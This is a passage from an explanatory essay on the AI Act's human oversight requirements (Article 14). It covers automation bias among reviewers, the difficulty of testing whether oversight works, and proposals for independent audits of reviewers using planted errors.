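These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them less than a week before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association. Until then, Article 14 can influence companies only as they prepare for it. Even once it applies, it will usually not cover reviews of AI-written code or a programmer's approval prompts, because most coding tools are not high-risk systems under the Act.

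The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does too little to address how design and context cause automation bias. A provider can warn reviewers not to trust the system too much, but the reviewers' employer decides how much time they get for each case. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that reviewers must catch.

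Inspectors may also struggle to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that ordinary compliance tests cannot easily check this. An inspector can confirm that a company has appointed a reviewer, but that doesn't show that the reviews are effective, just as the certificates signed by staff at Clapham didn't show that the checks there were effective.

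Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. This protects against one careless reviewer, but if both become careless, many more errors get through, and an inspector would still find the required two confirmations.

Requiring a human reviewer can leave someone to take the blame for harm they couldn't prevent. Passi and Singh write that "a loop can exist formally while failing substantively". They use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb responsibility for failures that others shaped.

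Rasmussen discussed a similar problem in workplace safety. Detailed American safety rules took six to ten years to write, which was too slow for fast-changing technology, so regulators came to rely more on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. Critics found this too loose to enforce. Governments responded by requiring companies to document how they met such duties and to disclose the evidence to regulators and the people at risk.

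Regulators could treat human oversight in the same way. A company would have to report how many planted errors its reviewers caught, how long they spent on each case, and how often they stopped or changed a decision. Regulators could then see review getting weaker even when every reviewer position was filled. Companies would have an incentive to plant easy errors, so someone independent would have to choose the errors. That person would also need access to the AI system's records. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure such access, and the right to an independent assessment, before they adopt an agent, because they might otherwise depend on the vendor's goodwill after a failure.
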